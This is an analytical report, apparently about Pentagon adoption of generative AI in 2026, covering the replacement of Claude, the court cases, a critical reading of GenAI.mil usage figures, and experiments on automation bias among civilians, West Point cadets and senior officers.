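Replacing the weights was easier than adapting the prompts and workflows built around them. Maven used many that its builders had made with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, which cited Reuters. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Suppose a workflow asks Claude to list every vehicle in a report, one per line, and passes the list to a mapping program. If the new model adds a polite opening sentence, the mapping program may treat that sentence as a vehicle. Someone has to find and fix such faults one at a time. A former defense official told the BBC that these systems are not plug and play and that removing one after integration is painful.

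Users also had to learn the new models' mistakes. According to Scientific American, people who had spent months with Claude had learned by trial and error which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that switching models would briefly increase automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants), because staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. For instance, an analyst who knew that Claude tended to confuse two similar ship names would check the names carefully and might miss that the new model had the dates wrong.

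The move most affected people who had built the most customized workflows and understood the model best. Their judgment is probably the most valuable to an agency that wants to understand AI. Some of their knowledge no longer applied after the move, but they could also learn from it. Someone who has used only one model can't easily tell its peculiarities from the limits of AI in general, and trying the same task on three models is a quick way to learn the difference.

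Sankar's claim of no operational impact is consistent with all of this. If the Pentagon kept Claude running until each replacement worked, operations could have continued while many people spent weeks rewriting prompts and relearning their tools. A sudden withdrawal would have been a much harder test. Kahn said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

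The obvious remedy is to keep several models available, as Michael now advocates. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, which the Pentagon was getting rid of and had little reason to update. But it suggests that relying on a single supplier can leave users with an outdated idea of the best available AI. Open-weight models such as Nemotron offer further protection, because an agency that has a copy can't easily lose it in a dispute with the developer. However, someone has to approve, update and test each model on every network.

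### The court cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two cases with opposite results. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, permanently blocked one designation. She ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company due process. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes the CNN and Reuters accounts. Reuters wrote that the ruling had ended the standoff.

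The following week, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Curi described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic. Michael accused the company of shopping for a friendly court in California and said that the other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more important.

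The Pentagon won that case on September 25, as reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges voted two to one to accept the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On an air-gapped network, this argument is stronger for future versions of a model than for the one already installed, because Anthropic can't change the installed weights but could change how the next version behaves before it is delivered. The same is true of every company that supplies a closed model, so the argument depends on how much the government trusts the company.

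On October 13, The Next Web reported, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither case did much to change which model analysts could use. When Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, the Pentagon had already moved most of its classified work elsewhere, and it kept moving the rest. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove the label. Lin wrote that the military should have wide latitude in choosing the companies it works with, so the Pentagon could lawfully choose not to resume buying Claude. If it did resume, its engineers would have to reconnect Claude to systems they had spent most of 2026 adapting to other models.

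## What usage figures and users' accounts show

By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI almost every day. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, gave these figures at a conference, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

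A large share of the workforce has at least tried a frontier model at work. It is much harder to tell how much they used it or what they learned.

### The counts

The starting figure of 80,000 users is unreliable. Mazol's boss, Emil Michael, also used it but dated it to December 2025, in remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Air Force's NIPRGPT had reached 80,000 users by the fall of 2024, not counting anyone on CamoGPT or Ask Sage. Both officials may have been repeating an old figure for one chatbot, in which case the true baseline was higher and the growth since then smaller.

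GenAI.mil gained users fastest just after its launch in December 2025. A Pentagon official put the total at 1.1 million unique users on February 2, in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The total passed 1.3 million by May 1, according to KSL, and was almost 1.7 million by July 2, according to Kelley. The total Mazol gave in late September was no higher than July's.

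Two days after Mazol spoke, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for everyone who had ever logged in. The two figures can't both be right, and Mazol was probably using an old total. ChatGPT and Grok had become available on the portal on August 31, which may have attracted new people. It may also have led the Pentagon to count someone who opened two models as two users.

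Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" is harder to defend, although *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated it. In May the Pentagon put the total number of prompts at more than 57 million, according to *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026). If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have sent that many in 38 days, but the portal had been open for about five months. Michael probably meant that 1.5 million people had used the portal at some point.

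Spread evenly over the 1.3 million users at the time, 57 million prompts comes to about 44 each, or roughly two a week. Use was surely uneven. But even if near-daily users made up the same share of the total in May as in September, about 29%, and sent every prompt, they would have averaged only about 150 each, or between one and two per working day. Many of them joined partway through, and use may have grown by September. Even so, the "power users" of that spring were mostly not people who spent hours working through problems with a model.

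### What a login can mean

A count of "unique users" normally includes everyone who has logged in at least once, so someone who used Gemini once in December counts the same as someone who drafts budgets with it every morning.

GenAI.mil also handles only unclassified work, so its users may include intelligence analysts who have never asked a model about a secret report. In September, Harper also reported that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, which is the closest thing to a count for secret networks. But Maven does much besides running language models, and a person can use it without typing a prompt. In March, Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are".

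The total is also a poor guide to how many people could benefit. Mazol's 1.7 million is 57% of 3 million personnel, but only 49% of the 3.5 million Michael cited. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, noted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that many of these people are mechanics, so the share among office workers is presumably higher.

Usage figures may also reflect pressure from leaders. On launch day Hegseth told the whole workforce to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. The Navy made GenAI.mil its "mandated platform". Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense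 policy documents, to the portal. The usage figures may therefore now include people who only want to look up a travel regulation.

One official told Vincent that team members had to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill". An analyst could comply by pasting a finished memo into Gemini and ignoring the suggestions. But the rule also applies to skeptics, who would never have volunteered for a trial. If their opinion of the technology improves, self-selection can't explain the change, although a wish to please the boss could. The official didn't say whether the team's work had improved.

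### Claims about time and quality

Officials claim large benefits. Michael said that staff could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Glassman told an understaffed team to do its best on such a report with GenAI.mil, and a week later the team called the result its best in five years. The CDAO wrote that users had cut many tasks "from months to days".

None of these claims came with a method or an error rate. The team in Glassman's story evaluated its own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report. Michael's five hours may not include the time needed to check a long document for invented facts.

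Glassman doubted there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what people gained by switching from typewriters to Microsoft Word. This seems too pessimistic about a report that the same office writes every year. Someone could compare the hours spent on the AI-assisted version with the previous year's, and ask readers who don't know which version had AI help to count the mistakes in both.

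### First reactions in December 2025

The first users were divided, and some weren't sure the portal was real. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their work computers, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked them.

An infantry corporal used Gemini to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't thought of, though he warned that users must check everything. A reservist used it for 60-day training plans, which were fine but lacked military doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until the Pentagon explained which tasks it was for.

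People's earlier experience with AI tools affected their opinion of GenAI.mil. The Army official had tried several military-supplied models and considered Gemini one of the best, possibly the best. A defense official who preferred the older tools said that people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which was about to close. The corporal had previously used only public chatbots. Michael later argued that adoption was quick because staff "knew what it could do" from their private lives. The corporal's experience fits that explanation, but Michael gave no figures, and the reservist said that some colleagues might have had little or no exposure to generative AI.

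Gemini also appeared to draw on stored copies of web pages unless the user turned this setting off, which a defense official called "catastrophic for accuracy". For example, someone asking about a regulation might get a superseded version from an old page. "Catastrophic" is probably too strong, since Google reportedly marked material from such pages, and a model without them can also get a regulation wrong. But the official was right that a beginner wouldn't know to look for the setting, and the Pentagon had provided no training. By June, 50,000 people, about 3% of users, had signed up for training, and others were on a waitlist.

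### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

In September 2026, another official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with Claude, on a subscription the official paid for, produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said they lacked API access to GenAI.mil at work, as well as the ability to build agents and a way to use the model inside an email inbox.

Such features could save hours. Suppose the official has 40 messages to answer. If the model is connected to the inbox, the official can tell it to sort the messages and draft replies, and then read the drafts. With only a chat window, the official has to copy each message in and each reply back out. The replies may be equally good either way, but the copying takes up much of the morning.

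The twelvefold difference is one anonymous official's estimate, and it shouldn't be applied to anyone else. The official can't lawfully take most government work home, so the tasks done at home and at work were probably different. "Government systems" may also include slow computers and awkward software unrelated to AI. The official had also become very good at using Claude through practice.

The list of missing features is better evidence than the ratio because colleagues can check it. It also suggests a limit to what people can learn from using GenAI.mil alone, since the official had to use both systems to see the gap.

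### The 100,000 agents

The complaint about agents is puzzling, because staff made more than 103,000 of them within five weeks of getting a tool to build them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The Pentagon added the tool, Google's Agent Designer, to GenAI.mil on March 10, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an assistant for it.

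The official and the Pentagon most likely meant different things by "agent". Some of the most popular assistants draft after-action reports or estimates of what an operation will require. A person supplies the material, and the assistant returns a draft in a set format. The official wanted software that could work directly in an inbox and be called by other programs. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised assistants that could carry out several steps and take in various sources of data, but it didn't mention inbox access or use by other programs. The official may instead not have heard of Agent Designer; the Pentagon was still teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in late July.

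The number of agents also shows little about their use. The Pentagon counts each time a person uses an agent as a session, and it had recorded 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, an average of about 11 per agent. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week, the typical agent must have had far fewer than 11. In mid-April, staff were averaging about 180,000 sessions a week, below the average of at least 220,000 since launch. Some of the early sessions were probably people trying out a new tool.

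Later figures are no clearer. The May post that CDO Magazine relayed gave 870,000 sessions, fewer than the April total. A running count cannot fall, so either the definition had changed or the figure was old. In June, DefenseScoop still reported more than 100,000 agents, while the CDAO referred to "hundreds of thousands".

Before Hegseth ordered Claude's removal, some Pentagon developers had built agents that sifted through vast amounts of data, and many used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story published by Air Force Times, reported their frustration at losing both.

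### Which model users preferred

In the same March 2026 story, Pentagon staffers, former officials and IT contractors said they considered Claude better than the alternatives. One contractor called it "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor added that career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

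Michael's account in September, that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster still, was nearly the opposite (Vincent).

Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to praise the replacements. He was also relaying other people's opinions, and they may not have been frank with him. One official told Reuters that staff were complying with the order because "no one wants to end their career over this".

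Reuters' sources had less to fear, since many spoke anonymously, but they had a stake too. The contractors faced months of recertifying systems, and the staff had spent a long time learning how Claude tended to respond. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the preference for Claude. KSL's May article repeated the staff's view but cited the same Reuters interviews, so it isn't a second source.

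Both accounts may have been accurate at the time. They are six months apart, a long time in AI, and Michael was talking about newer versions of ChatGPT. His praise of Grok is also compatible with the contractor's complaint, because a user notices speed at once but notices inconsistency only after asking the same question twice.

In December, a defense official rejected the idea of ranking models, telling DefenseScoop that they are "all good at different things". The official cared most about how much a model editorialized, a sensible concern for anyone summarizing intelligence. Now that GenAI.mil offers three companies' models, the Pentagon could partly settle how they compare by having staff grade answers without knowing which model wrote them.

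### Computing capacity

Even if the Pentagon approved every feature on the official's list, it might not have the computers to run them. "We don't have the capacity," its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September, adding that the whole industry has this problem (Harper).

Agents make the shortage worse because they run the model again at every step. A task with 30 steps may need 30 or more times as much computing as a single answer. The features that would do most to close the gap between the AI that staff can use at home and at the office are therefore among those that need the most computing.

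Capacity is harder to find for secret work. Michael said in June that secret and top secret work needs an air-gapped cloud that only the Pentagon can use. The Pentagon therefore can't rent spare commercial servers for this work when demand is high. It was requesting close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for its "AI Arsenal" program, which would pay for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Michael was defending a budget request, but Stanley's complaint suggests that the shortage is real.

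Stanley also proposed a cheaper remedy, matching the size of the model to the task. Reformatting a leave request, for example, doesn't require the largest model. But staff who mostly use small models will judge AI by them, as CamoGPT's users may have done in early 2025.

### Intelligence agencies and auditors

The intelligence agencies don't appear to publish user counts. The Cipher Brief describes the CIA's OSIRIS, which uses language models to summarize public material and has a chatbot for analysts' questions, but gives no number of users. It also reports that the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts are experimenting with ways to check and cite AI output. This implies some hands-on use, but not how much or on which networks. The best public figure is still the 10,000 people who could in theory access Microsoft's GPT-4 service in 2024.

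Independent audits could fill some of these gaps, but no public audit of GenAI.mil seems to exist. When GAO, the auditing office of Congress, studied generative AI at 12 federal agencies, it could review lists of AI uses from only 11, because the Pentagon is exempt from submitting one. The Pentagon's inspector general began a review in June 2026, announced in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), but the purpose is to check what became of recommendations in five earlier reports. The two reports most relevant to intelligence work, on language technology at the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and on the use of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, are both classified.

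Outside national security, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors and put patients at risk, according to FedScoop. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026. GenAI.mil is also unclassified, so a similar study of it should be feasible, and much of that study could be made public.

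## Surveys and experiments on how familiarity with AI changes judgment

Experiments can help show whether people who use AI judge it better than people who don't, which counts of users can't. Researchers can give everyone the same decision and the same advice, then compare people who know a lot about AI with people who know little. Two linked experiments did this with a military task, identifying aircraft. The "AI" in both was a line of on-screen text giving a recommendation, not a language model that participants could use, so the results are only indirect evidence about hands-on use.

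### Two opposite errors

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that people can show automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, even when they have information that contradicts it. Researchers call it an error of commission when an analyst accepts a model's mistaken claim that two shipping firms are the same company, and an error of omission when the analyst never looks for a third firm because the model overlooked it.

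*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives a military example. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents that killed three people. The crews' organization had become used to leaving the system on its automated settings.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is accurate enough to follow. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment.

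Making machines more accurate doesn't eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Presumably people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Even so, fewer mistakes may get through with the more accurate tool. If it is wrong once in 100 answers and its user catches nothing, one mistake gets through, compared with five for a tool that is wrong 20 times and whose user catches 15.

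### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Kahn, the CSET researcher who later commented on the removal of Claude, expected trust in AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. Those who know a little would trust it too much, because they think they understand it but can't yet see its limits. Those who know a lot would know when to check its output.

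This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after two psychologists who reported in 1999 that people with a shallow grasp of a subject tend to overestimate their competence. Later researchers used the term "beginner's bubble" for the stage just after someone starts learning.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. The survey took place in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until late November of that year, so few if any respondents can have used a chatbot of that kind.

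Each person went through these steps:

1. Practice: the respondent looked at five pictures of airplanes and decided whether each was friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. There was no time limit, and the survey gave the right answer immediately.
2. First answer: ten more pictures followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features partly or wholly hidden.
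3. Advice: a "team member" called the plane friendly or enemy. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also described the adviser either as having had extensive testing and training or as still undergoing both.
4. Final answer: the respondent kept the first answer or switched. In about a ninth of the rounds no advice came, and the first answer stood.

Respondents switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched about four percentage points more often on the harder pictures, and less than two points more often when the adviser was described as well tested. They followed humans more often than AI among well-tested advisers, but AI more often among advisers still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider a half-trained algorithm safer than a half-trained analyst.

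Confidence also affected how often respondents switched after AI advice. Those who got none of the practice pictures right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Respondents with above-average general trust in AI paid attention to whether the algorithm had finished its testing, while those with below-average trust mostly didn't.

Horowitz and Kahn tested their main idea with an index of AI background that combines several questions and runs from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the index. Familiarity and experience made up two fifths each. Familiarity included having read or heard about AI, while experience meant having done some programming or having used an application and recognized it as AI. Only 25 of 9,016 people got full marks on the quiz.

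With other factors held at their averages, the statistical model predicted that people with the least background in AI would switch to AI advice 20% of the time. The predicted rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. It also rose and then fell for familiarity alone (19%, 29%, then 22%) and for experience alone, the part closest to hands-on use (20%, 25%, then 18%).

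### Where the curve bends

The published coefficients show how much of this curve is based on responses from real people. They come from the June 2023 preprint. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) published the journal version in International Studies Quarterly the following March.

The model works in log-odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If *B* is a person's AI background, the model adds this amount to the log-odds of switching:

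1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

For small values of *B* the first term is larger, so switching rises with background. The squared term catches up later and pulls the curve down. The peak is where the slope, 1.289 − 3.094*B*, equals zero, at *B* = 0.42. Starting from 20%, the formula gives these results:

| AI background | Position on the scale | Change in log-odds | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 0 | 20% |
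| 0.23 | Average respondent | +0.21 | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | +0.27 | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary table | −0.04 | 19% |
| 1 | Top of the scale, which nobody reached | −0.26 | 16% |

The 16% therefore applies to a score that no one in the survey reached. The text of the preprint gives the highest score as 0.90 rather than 0.86, but the prediction at 0.90 is still about 19%. The curve doesn't drop back to its starting level until *B* = 0.83, close to the top score. The experiment gives little support to the idea that experts rely on AI less than complete beginners do.

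The fall from 25% to 19% lies within the range of observed scores, but only a small minority of respondents scored past the peak. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, well short of it.

In the raw averages, before any statistical adjustment, switching peaks at a background of about 0.2, near the average respondent, then declines and levels off beyond 0.31. This also supports a rise and fall, but the turn comes at a different level of background than in the adjusted results. The raw averages don't account for differences between countries or age groups, so neither version settles where the beginner's bubble ends.

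The effect is also small. An agency whose staff moved from the bottom of the scale to the peak could expect them to change their minds on AI advice in five more of every 100 decisions. The full model, which includes age, education and the difficulty of the picture, explains very little of the variation in who switched.

### Reliance and over-reliance

Switching after hearing advice isn't necessarily a mistake, and the curve includes both good and bad switches. The advice in this experiment was also worthless, because the researchers chose at random whether it would be right or wrong. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the best strategy was to ignore every adviser, whether human or AI, tested or untested.

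Respondents weren't told that the advice was no better than a coin toss, so it was reasonable for them to trust an adviser with "extensive testing and training". But the advice's poor accuracy makes it hard to interpret the results in terms of the two errors. By the usual definition, ignoring advice that is no better than chance isn't algorithm aversion, and the experiment can't show how people would treat an AI that is better than they are.

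An appendix to the preprint has more useful evidence. Among people who did poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that spoiled a right one. The share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Blind switching would be expected to produce a 50% share if first answers were right half the time, so people with more background seem to have chosen better moments to take advice.

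It's odd that people who knew more about AI did better, because knowing about AI doesn't teach a person anything about wing tips. Perhaps careful people both learn more about AI and look harder at pictures. The survey can't rule this out, because it compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone over time. An agency that gives its staff a chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that each of them will follow the curve as they learn.

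### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. In May 2025, they and Samotin, of the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, tested that claim by running the same experiment on cadets.

All 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course got an email invitation to the survey, and 236 finished it. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 respondents to the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

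The researchers thought officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions to a machine, or that their training might make them more careful with one. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine".

| | Civilians (2022) | Cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background | 0.25 | 0.41 |
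| Switched after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in training | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Automation bias (took wrong AI advice) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Algorithm aversion (did not take correct AI advice) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

The switching rates in the table come from the paper's text. Its summary statistics instead give 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians.

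Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between them. The cadets responded similarly to AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues connect the cadets' behavior to what West Point calls justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy.

Here, though, the description was unrelated to accuracy, since the adviser described as well tested was also right only half the time. The cadets believed the description, which is a good habit when an independent tester wrote it but less so when the vendor did.

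### What the cadets thought of AI

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage of people who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree.

| Statement | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +72.5 | +87.7 |
| AI is exciting | +61.6 | +79.5 |
| AI is dangerous | +16.2 | +36.2 |
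| AI is sinister | +6.9 | −32.8 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | +26.6 | −6.9 |

The last row is the most relevant to judging a model's work. Civilians tended to think AI was more accurate than people, and cadets tended to disagree. It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, because the statement isn't about a particular AI or task. A cadet in 2025 may have been thinking of a chatbot that had invented a reference for an essay, while a civilian in 2022 may have been thinking of a navigation app.

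Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described the flawed adviser in the experiment as a chatbot, which makes it sound much more like GenAI.mil than it was. Cadets could not ask the adviser questions, request its reasons or see its sources.

### How to read the error rates

Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the easier pictures, on which a careful person could check the advice against a guide. A key feature was hidden in the harder pictures, so even an expert might have had to guess.

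The rates of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. In rounds where the advice was wrong, civilians followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The margins of error are fairly wide (15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets), and the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, but the two ranges don't overlap.

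A bigger problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem to include people who had the right answer, saw the AI agree with it, and kept it. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so it would have recorded these people as rejecting correct advice. Its text describes the test as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 civilians each saw five easy pictures, with AI advice on about 45% of them. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI agreed, which is almost exactly the 1,592 in the table.

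Leaving these people out could change the finding. Suppose first answers were right as often as in practice, and nobody abandoned a right answer after the AI confirmed it. Civilians got correct advice in about 796 rounds. They would have needed it in about 382 of those rounds and ignored it in about 304 of the 382, or 80%. Cadets would have needed correct advice in about 59 rounds and ignored it in about 30 of them, or half.

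These are rough guesses, because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones and the result for cadets depends heavily on how many of their first answers were right. Still, Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't reduce algorithm aversion, and they based this on near-identical rates that may simply reflect how they counted. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

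### Whether AI background explains the difference

The cadets were clearly less likely than the civilians to take bad advice from an AI, but there is much weaker evidence that knowing more about AI was the reason.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and the gap between the groups remained, which counts against this explanation. But five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

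The same analysis gives some reason to doubt the theory about AI background. Cadets had about 60% lower odds than civilians of following wrong advice, but within the combined sample, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow it than people with less. The analysis tested for a linear effect and could have missed one that rises and then falls. But if knowledge of AI protected the cadets, one would still expect some sign of it among individuals.

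The earlier curve doesn't predict the cadets' behavior either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along it than the civilians, toward good judgment. The 2026 study weighted the index differently, but applying the original weights to the cadets' average scores gives a background of about 0.39, just short of the fitted peak, where predicted reliance on AI is highest. The civilians' average is 0.25. The curve therefore predicts that cadets would switch to AI advice slightly more often than civilians, about 25% of the time compared with 24%.

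This comparison is approximate because the newer study also counted a technical degree as AI experience. The raw averages from the nine-country survey, which peak earlier, would fit the cadets' results better. But the simplest explanation is that most of the difference came from something other than AI background.

The difference between the cadets and the civilians could have many explanations. One is that the two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on technology and that the average person was still a beginner in 2025, though they accept that wider exposure to AI explains some of the cadets' higher scores. If three years of news about chatbots' mistakes made everyone warier, civilians surveyed in 2025 might have answered more like the cadets.

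The civilians also came from nine countries, and 36% had a technical education, against 59% of the cadets. Cadets had trained for high-stakes decisions in general, and those who volunteered for the survey may have been more conscientious than the rest. The study compared West Point as a whole with civilian life as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of lessons about AI. The paper states that it cannot prove training was the cause.

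The result also may not extend to the rest of the military. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant given access to GenAI.mil without training might behave more like the civilians.

### How far this is from using a chatbot

In both studies, "experience" meant something quite different from working with a frontier model. The questionnaire asked about nine kinds of application, including search engines, translation sites, film recommendations and self-driving cars. One of the nine was a chatbot that gives advice or customer support, so a person who had used an airline's chatbot once could tick the same box as someone who used a language model every day.

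The experiments also gave respondents no way to learn when to trust the adviser, which is the main way that use could improve judgment. Respondents got feedback only in the practice rounds, before they met the adviser, and never found out whether its advice had been good. An analyst who works with a model for a month, by contrast, sees it succeed and fail and learns which answers need checking, as the people who used Claude on secret networks reportedly did.

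The advice was a single verdict on a picture, with no argument, whereas a language model gives fluent explanations. These could help users spot a mistake or persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust among people with little AI background, and that designs which push users to verify the output reduce automation bias the most. A chat window that shows the source passage next to each claim would be one such design, provided that people read the passage.

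An agency could run a more direct experiment by giving a current model to a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts for three months, and to the other half afterward. Before the second half got access, all the analysts would grade AI answers from their own field, some of them wrong, and predict how well the model would do on tasks they hadn't seen it try. Random selection would keep enthusiasts, who adopt new tools first, from skewing the comparison. NIPRGPT's early users had to wait for places, so the Air Force could have run such a trial by filling the places at random.

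### What senior officers say they would trust

Other military surveys collect opinions about AI without giving respondents a task. They can reach more senior people, including some who will decide what the services buy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55, and many had served for decades.

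Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something with random combinations of features to see which ones change people's ratings. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology with AI. The technology varied in nine ways, including its purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it, how many civilians died, who regulated it and which other countries had it. The officers then rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

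Officers' average trust rose with the technology's precision, from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum. In the main analysis, going from moderate to maximum precision added 0.11, a little under half a step on the five-point scale. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting troops (0.66) than for strikes. Their trust was higher when humans kept some control and when the technology was subject to international regulation.

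Even the least precise technology scored above the midpoint of 0.5, so these officers were mildly trusting on average. They were also selective, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. That goes a bit too far, because people can give sensible answers about an imaginary machine and still accept a real one's mistakes when they are tired. An officer who reads "maximum precision" in a survey also doesn't have to find out how accurate the system is, which is the hard part.

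The survey may also be weaker evidence about AI advice than its title suggests. Lushenko presents it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, but its scenario described Army forces using a new technology against a powerful enemy, on the ground, in the air or in space, and gave the casualties. The technology sounds more like a weapon or a drone than a model that summarizes reports for a general. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, a plainer account of the same survey, refers to partnering with AI "on the battlefield". Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and cites a study of senior British officers who weighed similar factors at every level.

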